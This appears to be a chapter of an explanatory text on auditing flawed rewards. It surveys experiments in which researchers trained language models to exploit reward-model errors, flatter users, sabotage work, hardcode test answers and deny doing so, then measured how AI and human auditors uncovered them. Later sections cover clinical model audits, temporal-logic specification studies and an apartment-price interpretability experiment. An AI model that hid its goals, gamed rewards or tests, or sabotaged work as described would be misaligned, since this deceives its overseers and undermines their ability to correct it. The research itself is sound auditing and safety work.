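A flawed reward causes harm through the system trained on it, so auditors can also look for the flaw in that system. In several recent experiments, researchers trained a model to have a particular fault, then gave it to auditors who did not know what the fault was. The auditors often found it, but seeing the model's internals rarely helped them more than asking good questions or seeing the training data. In most of these experiments, the auditor was an AI system.

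### Four human teams and a hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with human auditors. They invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They taught the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five and new errors that the researchers introduced later. It had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers then trained it not to admit this.

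Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. After exploring it freely, each team learned about one of its odd behaviours and had to explain the cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. A correct answer had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviours.

Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The best team found the crucial evidence after one researcher worked for 90 minutes. All the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and none had a sound model to examine, so the game could not measure how often auditors would report a problem in a sound model.

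### Internals or training data?

The crucial evidence was a small set of training documents that described the 52 errors. A team that found these documents could read about the errors directly or ask the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models.

The best team found the documents by examining the model's internals. It gave the model sentences about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse-autoencoder features that became active. One of these features responded to text about errors in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most were the documents. Some researchers use the same kind of labelled features to make reward models readable.

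The researchers later found that an ordinary search for training texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well, so this step did not need the model's internals. But the search failed when they started from a suspicious behaviour. Searching for texts like a chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

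The training data seems to have mattered more than the model's internals. This is weak evidence, because if one of the four teams had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model. The researchers point out that real training data may not contain a few documents that fully explain what is wrong.

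Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) later tested an AI agent on the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features, and it found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the search and the features were important to its success. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

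Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026) introduces a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic reports on its Transformer Circuits Thread that agents with this tool outperformed other agents on an automated audit and could succeed without the training data. So access to a model's internals can sometimes replace access to its training data, at least when the auditor is an AI.

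Features can also be hard to recognise. In their open replication of the game's model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active where the model exploited reward-model errors. In the original language model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on that meaning might have overlooked it. The researchers did not test whether the feature would have helped anyone.

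### An AI auditor and 56 models

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. To compare tools over many audits, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI auditor that starts afresh each time. The auditor in all of its results is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

The researchers trained versions of a language model, each to show one of 14 behaviours. For example, some flatter users, some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and some slip exploitable weaknesses into the reward functions they write. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit the behaviour. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

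The auditor could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times per set-up and finished each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if a second language model judged at least one guess to be right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
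| Batches of answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues first reported success rates of about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the best tools. They then found a mistake in the training data of some of the models, retrained those models and repeated the experiments, which produced the figures above. Every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor had ten guesses, so these rates measure hits but not false alarms.

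With each of the three best tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all of the audited model's responses at once. None of the three uses the audited model's internals. The five tools that read or change internals helped mainly with the easiest models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change with an internals tool |
|---|---|---|
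| Documents | Less effective | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Less effective | +0.9 points |
| Documents | More effective | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | More effective | −3.8 points |

These averages slightly understate how well the better tools did, because they include the attempt to make models more honest, which did badly everywhere. The other four tools average about 51% on the easiest models, compared with 40% for chat alone. But batches of text continuations reached 87% on the same models.

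The tools helped much more with some models than with others. One of the easiest models to audit argued against AI regulation when specific laws came up. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that answers questions about internal activity, and in 15 with each of two batch tools. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no internals tool helped, but the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts by having the model write user messages, many of them in the voice of imaginary Anthropic employees.

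Results like these depend heavily on how researchers plant a fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted gender and race biases in medical settings. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an AI auditor found it by questioning the model (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) reports that a tool for reading a model's internals can appear useful merely because it prompts better questions. When models explained themselves honestly, questioning them worked at least as well as any such tool.

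### Why good evidence did not lead to answers

Sheshadri, Ewart and their colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour, without involving the auditor. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

The auditor often left useful tools unused. In two-thirds of the audits where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did so. The batch version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours that the auditor found only about 15% of the time with the ordinary version.

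Noisy tools also distracted the auditor. When it read summaries of another program's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these audits, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed up these false leads.

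The auditor also failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the answers to the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew much more cheerful as conversations went on. The summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

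People might do better than the agents. The researchers expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents, and the earlier work on auditing agents found that the agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. But people can also miss evidence they are shown, as Khanna and colleagues' reviewers did with diagrams of an agent's reasoning.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent held thousands of test conversations with the models and wrote a report on each. The reports and the conversations' average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read the conversations with the most worrying scores and sorted all five correctly within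 two hours. The agent had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually but left them out of its overall reports.

This test included harmless models, and the human auditor raised no false alarms. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. However, the experiment had only one auditor and five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. The auditor also worked only from the models' behaviour, so the result shows the value of having a person read the evidence, but not the value of seeing the models' internals.

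### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect inside a model than natural ones, because they come from brief training on a narrow subject. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviours that had arisen naturally. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the same mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

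The researchers turned such cases into a test of simulatability. An AI predictor received a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for the two models in the main test, nor did any of them help when the researchers tried predictors from three different companies.

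The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases in which the change mattered. The AI predictors had to make the connection themselves, as the reader of a list of reward terms does. People might draw better conclusions from these tools than the AI predictors did.

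### Clinical models audited through questions alone

In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested an AI auditor that could not see the internals of the models it audited. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, they used records from about 11,700 stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability. They made three flawed copies of each and mixed the 24 flawed models with the eight clean ones. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could invent patients, request a model's predictions for them and run calculations on the results. It audited each model three times and did not know which ones were flawed.

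| Planted flaw | Audits that found it |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk too low for a group, such as older patients with high blood pressure | 24 of 24 |
| A risk factor reversed, so that drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| A sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age | 24 of 24 |

The flaws were large. With the first kind, a patient with a 50% risk would get a prediction of 27%. The overall hit rate was 96%. But the three audits of each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The auditor missed only the smallest reversal.

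The auditor reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, or something true only of certain patients. About 15% of the checkable reports described a problem that the researchers couldn't find in the model. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, so a hospital that rejected any model with a reported problem would have rejected nearly all the clean ones. The order of the reports was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

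An ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws with no failed reports. It had an advantage because they knew which kinds of flaw to search for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the auditor's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show how well the auditor would find an unexpected one.

Liu and Yang compared access to internals more directly in an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026). They trained a small network on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The training records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The same AI auditor then looked for groups with distorted predictions in this network and in one trained on complete records.

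| What the auditor had | Found the affected group | False alarms on the sound network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights, no calculator | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Predictions only and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Seeing the weights made no clear difference once the auditor could do calculations, though three attempts per row could miss a moderate effect. The auditor could also see the network's 209 weights but not read them as one would read a reward with named terms. The later study tested access to weights only on two clean networks, and only for its effect on how accurately the auditor described them. Access again made little difference.

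Repairing the bias was harder than detecting it. Liu and Yang asked the auditor to raise the affected group's risk by exactly 1.6 on the network's log-odds scale and leave everyone else's unchanged. No smooth network can do this, because its predictions can't jump at the age of 65. In all three attempts, the auditor raised every patient's score by 0.8. That minimized the largest error for any patient, but it left half the bias in place and made everyone else's predictions wrong. When the researchers also specified how much error they would accept and provided a calculator, the auditor raised the group's scores by about 1.5 and changed other patients' scores by an average of 0.2.

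## Checking formal specifications of robot behaviour

Engineers can also direct a robot by writing rules in a formal logic, and a program then works out a plan that obeys them. Many researchers call such rules interpretable because a person can translate every symbol into words. Two experiments tested whether people could tell from the rules whether a robot that followed them would always succeed. In the first, participants scored slightly lower than they would have by approving every set of rules without reading it.

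### One formula and the runs it permits

Signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities may change over time. Its formulas combine simple comparisons with operators that fix when each comparison must hold. The operator G ("globally") means at every moment in an interval, and F ("finally") means at some moment in it. Let s be the robot vacuum cleaner's distance from the stairs in metres, and d its distance from its dock. The owner might write

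G[0,30](s > 0.5) ∧ F[0,30](d < 0.1),

where ∧ means "and" and the times are in minutes. In plain English, the machine stays more than half a metre from the stairs for the whole half hour, and at some point in that time it comes within ten centimetres of its dock.

The owner wants the machine back on its dock when the run ends. But the machine starts on the dock, so it satisfies the second half of the formula at minute zero and may then run out of battery elsewhere. Replacing the second half with G[29,30](d < 0.1) would fix this by requiring the machine to spend the last minute at the dock, though neither version requires it to clean anything.

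A formal specification is a formula that divides a robot's possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones. Computer programs can prove that a robot obeys the formula (verification). A person still has to decide whether the formula captures what people want (validation), which means judging every run it permits.

Checking a reward is similar, because its text doesn't list the behaviours it encourages either. The reader of a specification looks for the worst behaviour it allows, rather than the behaviour that scores highest. This is easier in that nobody has to add up points over time, which the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study often failed to do. But a specification is flawed if it permits even one bad run, whereas a bad run does harm under a reward only if it outscores the good ones.

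### A common claim with no tests behind it

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science research in support of their approach, but none of the three used the cited methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on people outside the author team.

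Some formulas in this literature are hard to interpret even after translation. One formula, which a program learned from data, includes the condition that a quantity z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. A person can read that condition without knowing what the system will do. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse whether a specification has a precise meaning with whether people can interpret it.

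### Will the robot always win?

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited members of formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag. Each case showed a starting position on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved.

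Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it permits a plan that loses.

Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Beforehand, they had studied the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer received another $25.

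The specifications were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols, and came in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second was structured English, with the symbols translated into words, one condition per line, and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. The third was a decision tree, a format that Bewley and Lecue also use for rewards.

On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%.

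The format made no significant difference. If the three formats were about equally common, each received roughly 620 answers, so the study would probably have detected a large advantage for any one of them. Participants still tended to prefer the structured English, and several said that spelling out the symbols helped. Longer and more deeply nested specifications received slightly more wrong answers, but this trend was not significant either.

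These results weaken the case that translating a specification, or a reward, into friendlier notation helps people check it. They don't show that reading is useless, because everyone saw the specification in some form and no group was given an alternative, such as recordings of the robot.

### A tendency to approve

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that permitted a loss (d = −1.12). Here d is Cohen's d, the difference between the average numbers of right and wrong answers divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

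Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a specification that permits a winning plan can also permit a losing one. An owner who reads the vacuum cleaner's formula might likewise picture the machine cleaning and then docking, and approve the formula on that basis.

The scoring may exaggerate the bias somewhat. It also counted participants as wrong if they rejected a losing specification for the wrong reason, by answering that no plan could satisfy it, even though an auditor who did that would still have stopped a flawed specification. The tendency to approve also depends partly on how readily people object, which different instructions or payments might change. In the experiment, a missed flaw had no worse consequences than a false alarm, but in real use it could cause an accident.

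Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09), so their confidence was almost no help in spotting their mistakes. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods, based on self-ratings that the researchers lowered when someone's explanation showed that they had misunderstood the term. These 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

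Familiarity did help a little; its rank correlation with score was 0.28. The trained participants were therefore somewhat better than the others and much more confident. With only 13 people, though, the study could have missed a modest link between their confidence and their accuracy. The researchers also note that formal-methods experts often work with specifications at a higher level, for example by using them to learn a system's properties, and don't necessarily practise checking them by hand.

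### Making people show their work

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to stop people from approving a specification after imagining a single success. They used a similar game, in which the blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The 55 participants again came mostly from the general public. Each judged ten specifications, longer than before (43 to 97 symbols), and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

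One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw example paths for the robot. Before calling a specification valid, they had to draw three permitted paths on which the robot won. To call it invalid, they had to prove it by drawing one permitted path on which the robot lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

| | Average accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
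|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations puts the effect of drawing with feedback on accuracy between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16. The scoring also put the feedback group at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers marked an answer wrong whenever somebody gave up on drawing a path and guessed, which happened on 8 of the group's 160 questions.

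Overall accuracy was 65%, 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The margin was similar in the first study, where accuracy was 45% and guessing among three answers would score 33%. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy at this level unacceptable for most real uses.

The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear, as whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. This may be because there were only two possible answers, or because the task drew attention to losing paths. The result suggests that the bias depends on how the question is asked. The paths people drew still show traces of the bias. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a flawed specification had often drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find permitted wins but missed the permitted losses.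 Others had trouble with the rules, since 34% of the paths this group drew broke the specification.

Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as no group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Participants with more science and engineering experience were more confident overall, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (r = 0.53) than for right ones (r = 0.32).

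One participant described a promising strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get itself tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. The same habit would help people find flaws in a readable reward model. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, whose jobs involve finding loopholes, do better than formal-methods experts. They did not test either idea.

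### What trained readers can do

Some studies of trained readers found much higher accuracy. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 university students after about two months of a course in Z, a language for specifying software. In a typical question, students read a small specification and some input, and had to give the result.

| What the question tested | Correct answers |
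|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| "If … then" statements | 79% |
| Operations that leave some cases undefined | 63% |

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that people can understand specifications after modest training. They say this challenges earlier experiments by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in which computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned as loosely as people do in everyday language. In the new study, students had serious trouble with "if … then" statements only when one was nested inside another, and accuracy on those fell to 66%.

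Siu and colleagues reply that the best result came from recognising symbols, and that accuracy dropped when the questions required more than that. Validation also differs from working out the result for a given input, which tests simulatability, because it requires thinking of the run that causes trouble.

The 63% is the most relevant figure for rewards, because it concerns omissions. If a Z specification does not define what happens to a quantity in some situation, anything may happen to it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs, in which a quantity stays the same unless an instruction changes it. If so, the students made a sensible assumption without noticing that the specification left the matter open. Someone who reads a reward with no term for noise could make the same mistake by assuming that the machine will be quiet at night.

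### Misreading "until"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of signal temporal logic without numerical time limits, contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then surveyed students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the students made mistakes in 23–24% of answers and the researchers in 15%. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

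Many of the errors followed a pattern. The table applies three common ones to the vacuum cleaner.

| Formula | Misreading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| motor on *until* docked | The machine may never dock | The machine must dock at some point |
| motor on *until* docked | The motor must be off once the machine docks | The motor may keep running |
| docked | The machine docks at some point | The machine is docked at the start |

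About half the students in one year made the first mistake when they translated formulas into English, as did two of the researchers. The second mistake would be worse for an auditor, who would approve the formula believing that it switches the motor off.

These errors may help explain why structured English did no better than formulas. The everyday meaning of "until" varies with context, so readers can misinterpret a translation that keeps the word. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hurley and colleagues left the "until" operator out of their specifications and people still struggled.

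*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later survey by some of the same researchers (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), tested three skills separately. The table gives the share of wrong answers for three of the survey's groups. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so comparing tasks within a group is safer than comparing groups.

| Task | UK students in a specialist course, 2023 | Attendees of a research symposium and their colleagues | US students new to the logic |
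|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one run satisfies a formula | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 20% | 39% |
| Write a formula | 21% | 34% | 63% |

In every group, people made the fewest mistakes when they judged a single run, though they may find it harder to recognise a run that breaks the formula than one that satisfies it. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers collected for *Little Tricky Logic*, right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every set of questions except one, in which the run broke the formula.

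Structured language may help people more with writing specifications than with checking them. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues compared linear temporal logic with a language for processing events and with ready-made patterns for common requirements. Participants wrote correct specifications most often with the patterns, though more advanced users apparently did just as well with the event language. The experiment tested only writing, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that structured English failed to help people check specifications.

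### Letting a program find the revealing run

Language models can now turn plain-language requirements into logical formulas, but the people who have to check those formulas may not know the logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests giving them a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and a picture of the formula as a timeline. Since structured English did not help in the capture-the-flag study, written explanations need testing before anyone relies on them.

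Another approach is to show people examples of what a formula permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using a tool called STL Debugger while writing formulas for dangerous driving situations. The tool generates example behaviours from a formula, so that the writer can notice where the formula differs from what they meant. The researchers found it useful even though they were trained in logic, but they report only their own experience. Hurley and colleagues propose choosing examples that only just satisfy the formula. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because it can measure how close a run comes to breaking a rule. If the vacuum cleaner must stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairs and its closest approach is 0.6 metres, its margin is 0.1 metres.

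*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require people to read formulas. It starts with several candidate formulas for the same requirement. A program picks two and finds a run that one permits and the other forbids. The person says whether that run should be allowed, and the program uses the answers to eliminate candidates.

Some of the researchers surveyed for *Little Tricky Logic* misstated the requirement that a red light is on at exactly one moment. They wrote a formula meaning "at some moment the light is on, and after that it stays off", which also allows the light to blink several times before it goes off for good. Few readers would notice the error in the formula, but anyone shown a light that goes on, off, on and off again can see that it was on twice.

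Prasad and colleagues tested the method on people with essentially no knowledge of the logic, who needed a median of 8 to 13 judgments per problem. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study also worked with example runs, but they had to think of the revealing ones themselves, whereas here a program finds them. The method can succeed only if a correct formula is among the candidates, and it can't expose a consideration that every candidate leaves out.

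## An apartment-price model with visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used the kind of comparison group that the capture-the-flag studies lacked. Some people saw the weights of a formula that predicts apartment prices, while others saw only a box labelled "model". People who saw two weights were much better at predicting the formula's output. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw weights were worse at correcting a badly wrong price, unless a warning pointed out what was odd about the apartment.

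### Two weights and an adjustment

The researchers took data on apartments sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, and fitted a weighted sum of the same kind as the vacuum cleaner's reward. The simpler version uses two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A longer version keeps these numbers and adds weights for six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explain 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model looked on the screen.

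The researchers randomly assigned people to a model that used two or eight features, with its weights shown or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and arrows showed which ones the model used. A fifth group had no model.

Participants were members of the US public recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the real selling price. They entered both figures on sliders that ran from zero to $3 million.

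The last two apartments were unusual. The table compares them with an ordinary one, using the two-feature model.

| | Ordinary | Two bathrooms | Three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bathrooms × $350,000 | $350,000 | $700,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Square feet × $1,000 | $925,000 | $750,000 | $726,000 |
| Adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| Model's price | $1,015,000 | $1,190,000 | $1,516,000 |
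| Selling price | $925,000 | $649,000 | None (invented apartment) |

The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment, although they would leave its owner little room to live in. The weight works fairly well for ordinary homes, but the model doesn't account for whether a home is large enough for its bathrooms. This flaw would be dangerous in a reward. For example, a builder paid according to the model's price would have an incentive to keep adding bathrooms at the expense of living space.

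### Better at predicting the model, but not the price

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The table gives average differences, in dollars, for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Difference between | Two weights shown | Eight weights shown | Two features, no weights | Eight features, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's price and the model's price | 132,000 | 261,000 | 206,000 | 239,000 |
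| Own estimate and the model's price | 155,000 | 164,000 | 144,000 | 151,000 |
| Own estimate and the selling price | 233,000 | 248,000 | 232,000 | 234,000 |

The first row shows simulatability, or how well people could predict the model's output. People who saw two weights did best by a wide margin, but people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none.

This understanding did not lead to better estimates. The researchers had expected people who saw two weights to follow the model more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. Following it more closely would have made people's estimates more accurate, since the model's errors on these apartments averaged about $180,000, smaller than those of any group. The group without a model was off by $331,000.

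People who saw two weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box. This difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

### Correcting a price that is far too high

For the three-bathroom apartment, participants saw a model price of $1.5 million. The two groups that saw weights gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two black-box groups gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The people who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" corrected the price significantly less (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had pre-registered only that the groups would differ, but they had intuitively expected visible weights to help.

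General distrust of black boxes can't easily explain this result, because the black-box groups stayed slightly closer to the model's predictions on ordinary apartments than the other groups did. They strayed further from the predictions only when the model was badly wrong.

For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the real selling price (p < 0.001). People without any model came closest to the selling price. Even someone who ignored the second bathroom and otherwise trusted the formula would have overestimated its price by $191,000.

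The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The main results held. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, people who saw two weights estimated $146,000 on average, and the other groups with a model estimated between $122,000 and $136,000.

In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the disadvantage of seeing weights disappeared. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

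weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the model's price, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, both groups that saw weights averaged 0.64, and the black-box groups averaged 0.55 and 0.60. The planned comparison, between the group that saw two weights and the group with the eight-feature black box, found no significant difference. But in an analysis of all four groups in the paper's appendix, people who saw weights moved significantly further towards the model (p = 0.001). In the corresponding analysis of the first experiment, people who saw weights stayed further from the model (p = 0.016). The results are therefore inconsistent on whether visible weights make people follow a model that is roughly right.

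### Did the weights overload people?

The researchers proposed two reasons why the third experiment turned out differently. One is information overload. People busy with the weights may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, but participants in the third experiment had studied each apartment before they saw any weights.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of what the model would predict stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates of the price. Those who knew the weights could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed each person's own first estimate instead.

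The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and did not ask them to guess the model's price. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a request to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
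|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Weights shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw weights again corrected the price less, by about $110,000 per apartment. Nobody guessed the model's price, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation.

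With the warning, the gap vanished for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it fell to $50,000 and was not statistically significant. The researchers tested the gap separately with and without the warning, but did not report a test of whether the warning changed it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the warning changed the gap for the larger apartment (p ≈ 0.01), but the evidence for the smaller one is weak (p ≈ 0.2).

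People who saw the warning still corrected the model poorly. The model would price the larger apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so $1.5 million is probably about $700,000 too high. On average, people took off $70,000 if they saw the weights and no warning, $180,000 if they had a black box and no warning, and $230,000 if they saw the warning.

Overload is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. It would explain why people who saw eight weights did poorly on ordinary apartments. But if more numbers distract people more, the people who saw eight should also have corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment least. Instead, people who saw only two weights stayed closer to the wrong price in both experiments that compared the two groups. Anchoring might account for this, because two weights are easier to add up. The fourth experiment removed the anchor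 but never showed anyone eight weights, so it could not fully separate the two explanations.

The weights may also have persuaded people that the model's price was reasonable. A price of $1.5 million looks strange for a one-bedroom apartment, but people who saw $1,050,000 of it attributed to bathrooms may have accepted that as an explanation. The warning named the problem and asked people to allow for it, so it could have worked by making that explanation less convincing rather than by restoring attention. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether participants understood why the model was wrong.

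### How much this applies to reward auditing

The participants had a different job from someone auditing a reward model. They were laypeople estimating apartment prices, and nobody asked them to look for flaws. They received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, however well they did. They corrected individual predictions and never had to judge whether $350,000 was a sensible weight. Data scientists who inspect a model for defects have more training and a clearer purpose.

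The researchers read the weights with such a purpose when they designed the trick apartments, because the weights let them see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms if nothing else changed. They note that visible weights make this kind of debugging easier. An auditor could search a reward model for trick cases in the same way.

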